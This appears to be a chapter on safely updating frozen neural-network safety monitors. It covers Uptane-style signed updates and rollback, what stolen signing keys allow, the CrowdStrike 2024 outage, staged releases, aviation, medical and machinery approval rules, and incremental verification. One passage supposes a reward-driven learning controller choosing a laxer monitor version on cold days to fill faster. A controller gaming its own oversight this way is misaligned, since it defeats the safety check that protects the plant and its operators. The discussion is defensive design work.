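A frozen monitor eventually needs correcting. Unless the weights are wired into the chip, engineers can send the correction through an update channel, the authorised route for replacing the monitor's code, weights or limits. The channel is a deliberate exception to the other protections. Attackers will try to use it, and the monitor's own engineers can send a faulty correction through it as easily as a good one.

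### The steps of a controlled update

Suppose the tank's engineers have retrained the network that predicts half a bar too low when the gas arrives cold. The installed network is version 7, and version 8 takes the gas temperature as an extra input. They could replace one with the other as follows:

1. The engineers build a single package containing the new weights, their scale factors, the limit and the program that runs the network, and they record its hash.
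2. They test that exact package with the controller the plant currently uses.
3. The people who hold the signing keys compare the package's hash with the one in the test report, then sign the package.
4. The engineers deliver it over a network or on a USB drive. Somebody who controls the route can delay or damage the package, but cannot alter it unnoticed.
5. The monitor's computer verifies the signature and hash, and checks that the version number is higher than 7 and that the package suits its hardware.
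6. It writes the package into a second memory slot while version 7 continues to run from the first.
7. For a trial period, both versions receive the same readings, but only version 7 can block the controller. The engineers compare version 8's predictions with the pressures that follow.
8. With the feed shut, the computer restarts from the second slot. If version 8 does not start properly within a minute, the computer restores version 7. Otherwise the engineers watch version 8 in service for a few weeks and then commit the update, after which the computer no longer accepts version 7.

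Several of these steps come from Uptane, an open standard for updating software in cars and trucks. It recommends, for example, that a vehicle's computers install updates only in safe conditions, such as when the vehicle is parked.

The second slot protects against attacks as well as faulty updates. *Uptane*, the 2016 paper by Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues that introduced the design, points out that if a computer has room for only one copy of its software, an attacker can send it junk data and leave it unable to start. A second copy of the tank's 2,000 weights takes almost no extra memory. If each slot has its own write lock, staff can unlock the empty one and leave version 7 locked.

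The engineers should measure the trial's length in cold deliveries rather than days. If one delivery in 20 is cold, a trial of 20 deliveries has a 36% chance of including none, while a trial of 100 has less than a 1% chance. The trial also can't show whether version 8 correctly predicts the results of proposals that version 7 blocks, because the tank never carries them out.

### Blocking old versions and bringing one back

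Version 7's signature stays valid after version 8 replaces it, so the computer also needs a version counter that it never lowers, to prevent version 7 from being reinstalled. Uptane uses two such counters, so a vehicle rejects a signed list of software if the list's version number is lower than the previous list's, and rejects a piece of software if its release counter is lower than that of the software it would replace.

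The same defence obstructs an emergency repair. Suppose a month after the engineers commit version 8, it starts to shut the feed for no reason on humid days. They try to reinstall version 7, but the computer rejects their copy just as it would reject an attacker's.

Uptane's deployment guide describes two ways around this. A manufacturer can give every version the same release counter, which makes it easy to restore an old version, but also lets anyone who takes over the server that selects updates do the same. The guide advises against this and instead recommends raising the counter only when the older software is too dangerous to run again. If the manufacturer later has to restore that software anyway, it issues the old contents under a higher number. On the tank, version 7's weights would return as version 9. Reissuing software this way is slower because the signers have to fetch keys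 they keep offline.

They could save time by signing version 9 and locking it in a safe before releasing version 8. A thief could use that package to bring back the cold-gas error, but the risk seems acceptable here because the operators could allow for the error by lowering the limit. It would not be acceptable if version 7 had a flaw that let attackers take control of the computer.

Waiting longer to commit version 8 also makes it easier to return to version 7. But until the engineers commit version 8, an attacker who can make it appear faulty, perhaps by interrupting the monitor's power during start-up, can trigger that return.

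### What an attacker gains with each key

If one key can approve an update, whoever steals it can install anything. Uptane therefore splits signing between two servers. People control the Image repository, which holds the software, and sign most of its contents with offline keys. The Director repository is an automated service that decides which software each vehicle should install, so its everyday signing keys must be online. A computer that performs Uptane's full checks installs software only if both repositories have signed matching descriptions of it.

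Each repository further divides the work among four roles. The Targets role signs the hashes of the software, and on the Image repository it can delegate some of this signing to suppliers. Snapshot signs a list of the current release's contents, Timestamp frequently signs a statement of whether anything is new, and Root appoints and replaces the keys of all four roles. The combinations below assume that the attacker can also intercept the vehicle's connection.

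| Keys the attacker has | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| None | Block or delay updates |
| The Director's online keys | Combine genuine pieces of software that do not work together |
| Those keys, the Image repository's Timestamp and Snapshot keys, and one supplier's keys | Install anything on the computers that supplier signs for |
| The same, but with the Image repository's main Targets keys instead of the supplier's | Install anything on any computer |
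| The Root keys of both repositories | Replace every other role's keys, and so install anything |

Mismatched software can be dangerous even when every piece is genuine. If the tank's weights and scale factors were separate files, an attacker with the Director's keys could install version 8's weights and leave version 7's scale factors in place. Both files would pass their integrity checks, but the predictions would be wrong. Putting the weights and scale factors in one package prevents this mismatch.

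Uptane's protection is weaker on small computers that can check only one signature, because they rely on the Director alone. An attacker with the Director's Targets key and access to the vehicle's internal network can install any software on them. A safety monitor should perform the full checks, which are not demanding for a computer that updates a few times a year.

For the most powerful roles, the guide recommends requiring several keys, such as five of eight for Root and three of four for Targets. A thief then has to steal several keys, and the remaining signers can still sign when a few are absent. If each of four signers has a 0.8 probability of being reachable on a given night, at least three are reachable 82% of the time, slightly more often than a single signer would be. All four are reachable only 41% of the time. If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each key, the chance of getting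 three or more is about four in a million, provided the thefts are independent, which they would not be if the keys were kept in the same safe.

An attacker without any keys can still try to hide an update by resending an old signed statement that there are no new updates. Uptane limits this by making the statements expire, after about a day in the guide's example. The vehicle then needs a trustworthy clock, because setting the clock far ahead makes every valid statement look expired. On the tank, an expired statement should block new installations but leave the installed monitor running. Otherwise, an attacker could shut the plant down by cutting its connection.

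If someone steals the Director's online keys, the holders of the Root keys can replace them. The guide still recommends bringing the vehicles to a dealer, partly so that mechanics can inspect them. The equivalent for a plant is visiting every monitor.

*zk-ScalHard* (2026) calls Uptane the current industry standard for updating vehicles remotely. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) reports a formal analysis of Uptane that found six new vulnerabilities, which the standards body acknowledged, in addition to the five already known. This scrutiny is a good reason to adapt an established design instead of inventing one for each plant, and to expect that the update system will need updates too. But Uptane's scope explicitly excludes malicious code added to a package before it is signed, and Uptane cannot detect whether a genuine update works.

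### CrowdStrike's faulty update

On 19 July 2024, the American company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, its computer-security software, and crashed millions of Windows computers. Falcon does a job comparable to a plant monitor's. Its sensor, a program on each computer, observes what other programs do and can block malicious ones. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine.

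CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor, including its AI models, went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. The other kind, Rapid Response Content, was a set of rules describing suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike did not stage the release of these rules, so that the sensor could keep up with new attacks. The faulty update was Rapid Response Content, so it changed neither the sensor's code nor its AI models.

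The fault dated from February, when a new version of the sensor added a type of rule for detecting attacks that misuse a Windows communication channel. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm as long as every rule had a wildcard in the last field, because a wildcard matches anything and the sensor never looked at the missing value. One of the two rules released on 19 July had a specific pattern in field 21. When the sensor tried to read a 21st value, it read invalid memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

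The mismatch had passed six opportunities to catch it:

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor | The build tools did not compare the number of fields with the number of values |
| Automated tests with 12 cases | Every case used a wildcard in field 21 |
| Stress test in March | The test rule matched any value |
| Four earlier rules released in March and April | They also used a wildcard in field 21 |
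| Automatic validation of the new rules | The validator assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values |
| The sensor on the customer's computer | It did not check whether it was reading past the end of the list |

CrowdStrike had authorised the update and sent it through the normal channel, so a signature check could not have stopped it. Requiring more signatures would have helped only if one of the signers had insisted on trying the rules on a real computer first. The Stack similarly criticised the company for relying on its validator instead of testing the updates on real machines.

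CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. GeekWire reports that the fix involved starting each machine in safe mode, a minimal version of Windows, and deleting the file. Ten days after the release, about 99% of the usual number of sensors were online. A computer that kept the previous rules in a second slot and returned to them after a failed start could probably have recovered by itself.

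The tank's update could fail in the same way. Version 8 needs a gas temperature as well as the pressure and valve setting. If the program supplies only the last two, the network may read whatever number comes next in memory. If that number were a plausible temperature, the monitor would keep running and make wrong predictions. A crash would be better, because it would trigger the backup action.

CrowdStrike has since corrected the number of inputs and added a check for reading past the end of the list. Its developers now test each field with a real pattern as well as a wildcard. They also test every new rule, where previously they stress-tested one example of each type. New rules go first to a small group of machines (a canary release) and then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each. Customers can choose when and where to install new rules, although delaying a rule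 also delays protection against the attack it describes.

### When a fast release is worth the risk

CrowdStrike had a good reason to release rules quickly, and so might the tank's engineers, because every day of further testing is another day with the cold-gas error. A simple hypothetical model shows how to weigh the two risks. Let

- *r* be the number of dangerous events per day that the present monitor fails to prevent but the corrected one would
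- *D* be the number of days a fast release saves
- *p* be the probability that the fast release contains a serious fault that the slower tests would have caught
- *L* be the number of dangerous events such a fault would cause.

The fast release avoids *rD* events and causes *pL* on average, so it is better when

> *rD* > *pL*, or equivalently *p* < *rD*/*L*.

Suppose a company has 1,000 identical tanks, and *r* is 0.1 events per day for all of them together. A fast release takes 5 days and a full one, including official approval, takes 90, so *D* is 85 and the fast release avoids 8.5 events. If a bad update would cause 10 events, the break-even probability is 0.85, and the engineers should release the correction quickly unless they think it is very likely to be faulty. If a bad update would cause one event at every tank, *L* is 1,000 and the break-even probability is 0.0085, so even a 1%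 chance of a serious fault would be too high for a fast release.

Engineers will rarely know *p* that precisely. CrowdStrike had released four rules of the new type without trouble, but if just over half of such rules were faulty, four in a row would still work about 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that *p* is below 0.0085 would take about 350 successes in a row. The rules would also have to be varied, since CrowdStrike's four all left the same field untested.

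In the model, all events are equally serious, but a thousand simultaneous failures may be more than a thousand times as bad as one, because there aren't enough people to repair everything at once. Reducing *r* may also be better than hurrying. If the operators lower the limit to 7.5 bar whenever the gas is cold, the old monitor prevents most of the dangerous events and the engineers can take the full 90 days, though filling will be slower.

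### Releasing to a few machines first

Staged release reduces *L*. Suppose the company installs version 8 on 10 tanks, waits two days and then updates the other 990. The average time saved drops only from 85 days to about 83, so the fast release still avoids 8.3 events.

| Release | Events caused by a bad update (*L*) | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 tanks at once | 1,000 | 0.0085 |
| 10 tanks first, with a 90% chance of noticing the fault there | 109 | 0.076 |
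| 10 tanks first, with the fault certain to show | 10 | 0.83 |

In the middle case, *L* is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109. Waiting two days makes it acceptable to release an update about nine times as likely to be faulty, so the delay is well worth it.

How well this works depends on whether the fault shows in the first group. CrowdStrike's fault would have shown there, because the sensor crashed the next time Windows sent it the relevant kind of notification. A fault that affects only one tank in 100 is much harder to find. A random sample of ten tanks would include an affected one less than 10% of the time, and a sample of 100 would include one 63% of the time. The company should therefore choose the first tanks for their variety, including the coldest site and the oldest valves, and make sure each has an independent safeguard such as a relief valve.

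### Who should sign and who should start an update

The number of signatures required can also differ between stages of a release. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, a guide from the device-software company Foundries.io, shows how to require one signature for test devices and two for those in production. The tank's engineers could then try a correction on a test rig without assembling all the key holders, while a single stolen key would not be enough to send an update to a working plant.

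Separate people should hold the keys. Repository Service for TUF's *Signing Keys* gives the example of five administrators who each use their own Root key at a set-up ceremony. For the tank, one signer could come from the team that tested the network and another from the plant's safety staff, with neither reporting to the people who built it. A second signature adds little if that person signs because the first one did, so it would be better for one to confirm the test results and the other to rebuild the package from its source files and compare the hashes.

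The plant's operators should decide when an approved update starts, because they know when the tank is empty and who is available if something goes wrong. They should not be able to approve an update alone, since they are under pressure to keep production going and might prefer a monitor that intervenes less. The manufacturer should not be able to install an update without the operators' consent.

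The learning controller should have neither power. Even letting it choose between two approved versions would be risky. While the computer still accepts both version 7 and version 8, a controller rewarded for filling quickly could learn to select version 7 on cold days, when that version's error lets more gas in. Uptane's Director is an automated service that chooses among versions people have signed, but those versions are not meant to restrain the Director.

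The controller can still contribute evidence, because its records of proposals, predictions and actual pressures may reveal an error before the engineers notice it. Software can use those records to request a new version. Before training on the records, the engineers should check them against readings that the controller cannot alter.

If an uncommitted update fails, the computer should return to the previous version without requiring a signature and report the change. In an emergency, anyone at the plant should also be able to shut the feed without a key, so that nobody has to rush a signature to make the tank safe.

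## Approval rules for changing a frozen network

The signatures on an update show that a company's own staff approved it. In aviation and medicine, an outside authority must also accept the safety evidence, and the evidence it first accepted was for one particular set of weights. Aviation regulators have so far concentrated on approving a fixed network and reassessing it after a change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will also approve certain changes in advance. For factory machines and process plants, manufacturers and owners control more of the changes themselves.

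### One approved model in aviation

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. This non-binding guidance describes the evidence the agency expects until formal rules exist. Its main new idea is "learning assurance", planned work to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the trained model will handle new data.

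*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* compares this approach with that of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write as applicants, since they work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. They explain that under EASA's guidance, training takes place offline and the aircraft carries a static model under configuration control. In practice, this means keeping records that link the installed version to the data and training run that produced it.

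Even if every weight stays the same, a manufacturer that moves the model to a different onboard computer or changes the development tools must analyse which parts of the evidence to reassess. The manufacturer must also show that converting the model for the aircraft's computer has not made it worse. Pai found this kind of degradation when he rounded weights for a chip.

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which has finished training, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in operation. Its first approvals are for learned models that nobody updates after deployment. An early test case was a small Collins network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed in writing on how this evidence could meet the existing rules. This is a useful precedent for approving a frozen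 network, although a safety monitor acts automatically, while a pilot can ignore a poor altitude recommendation.

EASA's limits would exclude many such monitors. Aviation equipment is graded by the harm its failure could cause, from level A for a catastrophe to level E for no effect on safety. EASA says it will not initially accept machine-learning components that include items at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, it will accept only level D. Designers also may not use protection from other parts of the system to justify a lower level for an item inside a machine-learning component.

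A neural version of Auto GCAS on a civil aircraft would probably be at level A or B, because a mistaken manoeuvre near the ground could destroy the aircraft. Issue 02 covers only systems that a person oversees and can override, but Auto GCAS is most useful when the pilot is unconscious. A monitor acting with nobody in charge falls under EASA's Level 3, or advanced automation, which Issue 02 leaves for later.

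EASA has since begun to turn the guidance into rules, publishing a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by early September. EASA plans a further proposal to apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. The industry standard that should accompany the rules is still a draft, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), with publication planned for 31 December 2026.

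In June 2026 the agency also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) describes as adding reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. Adding reinforcement learning does not by itself permit networks to learn in flight, because engineers can do all of this trial-and-error training in a simulator and freeze the result before installation.

EASA's published advice on changes after approval is still general. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates. It lists configuration control, change management and cybersecurity among the evidence that authorities should consider, and suggests asking applicants how they will detect drifting data, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour in service. The paper gives no size of change below which a manufacturer could skip a new review.

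### Why a small change can reopen the whole argument

Such a threshold would be hard to set. In conventional aviation software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it. If they change a line, they can look up which requirements it affects and which tests to repeat. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that nobody can trace requirements to a network's weights this way. The usual measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program is also useless for a network, because a single test can exercise every neuron and score 100%.

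*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier aviation study that calls the link between a network's requirements and its implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". A frozen network normally gives the same output for the same input, so the paper overstates the point when it suggests that a trained network does not reliably do so. However, engineers lack a way to trace a changed weight to the requirements it affects.

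The single-weight version of the tank's monitor, which adds *w* times the valve opening to the current pressure, shows the problem. Suppose the engineers try to correct the cold-gas error by raising *w* from 0.028 to 0.038. The tank is at 7.2 bar, and the limit is still 8 bar.

| Proposal | True peak | Prediction with *w* = 0.028 | Prediction with *w* = 0.038 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold gas, valve 28% open | 8.5 bar | 8.0 bar (7.98), accepted | 8.3 bar, blocked |
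| Warm gas, valve 25% open | 7.9 bar | 7.9 bar, accepted | 8.15 bar, blocked |

The change stops a dangerous fill, but it also causes a needless shutdown on a warm day. Testing only the cold deliveries would have missed the shutdown. The engineers can find this side effect by multiplication when there is only one weight, but with 2,000 weights spread over several layers, they have to check the whole range of conditions again.

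*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that no finite set of tests can certify a network over a large space of inputs, which is why EASA also asks for measurable bounds on how well the network generalises and evidence that it is stable. All of this evidence applies only to the weights that were evaluated.

Some of the test evidence can be reproduced quickly. Suppose the engineers tested version 7 of the tank's network on 300 independent staged dangers and it caught them all. If its true miss rate in those conditions were 1%, it would have had only about a 5% chance of catching all 300. The engineers can replay the same recordings to version 8 in an afternoon. However, if they used some of those recordings to retrain it, the network has already learned the right answers, and the result is only weak evidence of how it will handle dangers it has not met. A plan for correcting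 a monitor therefore needs to reserve some test data that nobody uses for training.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA together with a device, listing the changes it intends to make later. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

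A plan contains:

1. A description of the modifications, specific enough for somebody to test whether each one has succeeded.
2. A modification protocol, which states how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks set in advance and release the update.
3. An impact assessment, which compares the changed device with the original, weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

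The FDA introduced the idea in a 2019 discussion paper on modifying AI-based medical software. One example is an intensive care program that reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies. If retraining achieves this under the agreed protocol, the manufacturer can release the new version and update the documentation. Claiming that the program can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead would require a new review, because the plan did not include that claim.

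To fill in the example, suppose the protocol requires the program to detect at least 95% of emergencies:

| Result or proposal | What the manufacturer can do |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms, 96% of emergencies detected | Release the update under the plan |
| Fewer false alarms, 93% of emergencies detected | Not release it under the plan |
| A new claim to predict emergencies 15 minutes ahead | Make a new submission |
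| A lower pass mark of 92% | Generally make a new submission, because this changes the plan itself |

The scheme is already in use. In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, along with a plan for future modifications to it.

The FDA's advance review of the test protocol suits a frozen network well, because the weights stay fixed between releases and the manufacturer has no result to defend when the FDA judges the test. But nobody outside the company has to examine the result before the update reaches patients, so the agency relies on the manufacturer to apply the protocol honestly and keep good records.

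A series of small changes could also add up to a large one. If a protocol let each version's detection rate for emergencies be one percentage point lower than the last, ten updates could lower it from 95% to 85%. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally authorised would prevent this. Similarly, when another company wants to show that its product is equivalent to a device with a plan, US law requires it to compare the product with the version of the device from before any changes under the plan.

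A plan also helps only with changes somebody foresaw. For the tank, engineers could have listed retraining on new measurements with the limit unchanged. They would have been less likely to list adding a gas-temperature input before they knew temperature mattered.

### Records and self-evolving functions in machinery

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the European Union's new machinery law, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to identify safety-critical software and data and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety software is installed and must collect evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not.

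Suppose a robot arm slows to 250 millimetres per second when a person comes near, and a technician raises the limit to 500. Under the Regulation, the machine should keep evidence of the change. The log of interventions and new versions of safety software must remain available for five years after each upload, in case a national authority requests it. The log would not prevent the change or an injury caused by it, so the manufacturer still needs a lock or a signature check.

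The Regulation also allows control systems with "self-evolving behaviour", but restricts what they may learn. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The machine must stay within its defined task and space. For software that performs safety functions, the manufacturer must also make it possible to record data about safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year.

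Such a machine must also be correctable at all times to keep it safe. A manufacturer that built a learning system's safety weights permanently into a chip would have to show how it could still meet this requirement, perhaps with an adjustable limit like Spiker's.

Manufacturers need an independent assessment body to certify self-evolving safety components that use machine learning. It is less clear whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving. A manufacturer could argue that it does not, because the network no longer changes, even though it came from a learning process. It is safer to ask the assessment body before relying on that argument in the design.

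The law treats an owner who changes a machine as the manufacturer of the modified machine if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change, and the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. An owner who retrains a robot's monitor could therefore have to assess and certify it. As with the FDA's plans, it helps if the original manufacturer has described the change in advance.

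### Modifying a safety system in a process plant

Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, the plant's owner must analyse how a modification could affect safety and obtain authorisation before making it. Government approval is not usually required for each change. If the modification could affect safety, the engineers return to the earliest development stage that it affects and repeat the work from there. They then test the modified system, update its documents and retrain the staff who use it. The assessment team must include at least one senior, competent person independent of the work.

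Lowering the tank's pressure limit from 8 to 7.5 bar is a modification in this sense because the limit is part of the safety requirements, but replacing a broken pressure gauge with an identical one is not. To change the limit, the engineers would start with the requirements and then test that the system trips at the new value. This is modest work for a conventional controller.

The procedure gives a starting point for new network weights but no method for the technical work. Fink, Adiego and colleagues write in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that IEC 61511 does not consider neural networks for safety instrumented systems. The question matters to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, because its engineers are testing networks for cooling towers and accelerator equipment.

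The reason is probably the kind of software the standard expects. Plant engineers normally program safety controllers in restricted languages, for instance by connecting ready-made blocks that compare a pressure with a limit. For software in general-purpose languages, IEC 61511 refers them to the broader standard IEC 61508. Ladkin explains that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle a "black box" whose inner workings engineers cannot analyse. Statistical testing could in theory handle such software, but experts disagree about using it for safety software.

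Newer documents partly fill this gap. Fink and colleagues mention ISO/PAS 8800 for cars and the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, and note that the new documents recommend mathematical proof for high-risk systems. But TR 5469 contains guidance, not requirements, so an owner cannot demonstrate compliance simply by following it. Ladkin adds that courts may still treat such a document as evidence of good practice.

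The gas and flame detectors with neural networks that Control Global recommended probably entered plants as complete devices that others had tested and certified. Plant staff can replace such a detector without changing its weights. An owner who wants a neural safety monitor today would find a sealed device easier to justify than a network that the plant's own engineers retrain.

### Reusing an earlier proof

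If every correction requires a new proof, faster proofs would shorten the wait. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) observe in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* that existing tools that give an exact answer have to start again after even a slight change to a network. They say developers therefore still judge networks mainly by their accuracy on test data. Their tool, IVAN, uses the proof for the old network to guide the proof of the same property for the new network.

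The networks are built from units called ReLUs, each of which passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. The verifier works as follows:

1. It calculates a cautious lower bound on the network's output for all permitted inputs at once.
2. If this is high enough, the property holds and the proof is complete.
3. If not, the verifier looks for a real input that breaks the property. Often it finds only a false alarm, because the bound was too pessimistic.
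4. It then chooses one ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one in which the number entering that ReLU is negative and one in which it is not. The bound in each case is more accurate.
5. It repeats this until it has proved every case or found a real violation.

Ugare and colleagues' example network has four ReLUs and two inputs, each between 0 and 1. The property to prove is that the output never falls below −14. The first calculation gives a lower bound of −21, which is too low to prove it. After four splits and nine calculations, the verifier has proved the property for all five remaining cases.

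The team then changes the weights slightly. Redoing the proof from scratch would take the same nine calculations, even though the new proof has exactly the same structure as the old one. IVAN saves work by starting from the old proof's final cases and removing splits that contributed little.

| Method for the changed network | Bound calculations | New splits |
|---|---|---|
| Start again | 9 | 4 |
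| Start from the old proof's final cases | 5 | 0 |
| Start again, but try the most useful splits first | 5 | 2 |
| Combine both improvements | 3 | 0 |

IVAN recalculates the bound for the new weights in each case, so the finished proof applies to the new network. It uses the old proof only to guide the search.

Choosing good splits matters because the number of possible cases doubles with each ReLU. A network like the tank's, with about 2,000 weights, might have two layers of 43 ReLUs each. Splitting all 86 would produce about 8 × 10²⁵ cases, so a practical verifier has to finish after splitting only a few.

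On average, IVAN was 3.8 times as fast as the existing method on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and 2.4 times as fast on image classifiers. The largest speed-up was 43 times. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, so it is larger than the tank's monitor but tiny compared with most modern networks. The image classifiers took small pictures of either handwritten digits or everyday objects. Fink and colleagues report that the best current verifiers have handled networks with tens of thousands of ReLUs, though the time they need can still grow exponentially.

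The method requires the old and new networks to have the same architecture, and it proves the same property of both. Version 8 of the tank's network has an extra temperature input, so the method does not apply to it. Engineers who expect to need another sensor could connect it from the start and set the weights on its input to zero. A later correction would then change only weights, although a large change would make the old proof less useful.

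Even a complete proof covers only part of the safety argument. A verifier could prove, for example, that the network predicts more than 8 bar whenever the pressure is above 7 bar and the valve is more than half open. Whether the tank would reach that pressure depends on the gas, the valve and the vent. Fink and colleagues distinguish proofs about a network's output from proofs about a whole control loop, which must also account for the plant's behaviour over time and are harder to obtain.

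Faster proofs may therefore shorten approval only slightly. If a 90-day approval includes ten days of computing for the proof, a 3.8-fold speed-up cuts those ten days to 2.6 and the total to about 83. Faster proofs may help more before approval begins, because engineers would have time to verify several candidate corrections, discard the bad ones and submit the best for approval.

### Known faults and lost evidence

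Slow approval causes harm too. During a 90-day wait, the 1,000 tanks with the cold-gas error would have about nine dangerous events that a working correction would prevent. The burden of approval can also discourage manufacturers from correcting small faults. Even the NF-15B team, which had much more freedom than a commercial manufacturer, left some small faults uncorrected.

Without review, nobody knows whether the correction works. An engineer who installs untested weights to fix one known fault could introduce any number of unknown ones. CrowdStrike's update shows how much damage a small, well-intentioned change can do. The case for review seems the stronger argument when a change could make the monitor miss dangers it used to catch, particularly if operators can reduce the known risk by lowering the limit while they wait.

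But engineers can correct the network without discarding the old evidence. They could leave version 7 in place, run version 8 beside it and allow a proposal only if both versions accept it. In effect, the monitor would compare the higher of the two predictions with the limit. If version 7 predicted 7.98 bar for a cold delivery and version 8 predicted 8.5, the monitor would block the proposal. Version 8 might be wrong in other ways, but it could not make the monitor accept anything that version 7 would have rejected.

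Most of the evidence that version 7 catches dangers would then still apply, unless the controller has started to create different ones. The engineers would need to test the small program that combines the two answers, repeat the timing analysis and measure the added false alarms. If each version needlessly stopped 2% of fills, the pair could needlessly stop up to 4%. A regulator could reasonably allow a faster review for this kind of correction, or approve it in advance under a plan like the FDA's.

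The arrangement is suitable only where the backup action is safe whenever the monitor triggers it. Shutting the tank's feed meets that condition, but an unnecessary pull-up during aerial refuelling does not. The arrangement also cannot fix a monitor that intervenes too often, because the corrected version has to allow proposals that the old one would have blocked. The old tests provide no protection for those proposals, so the full review justifies the delay.
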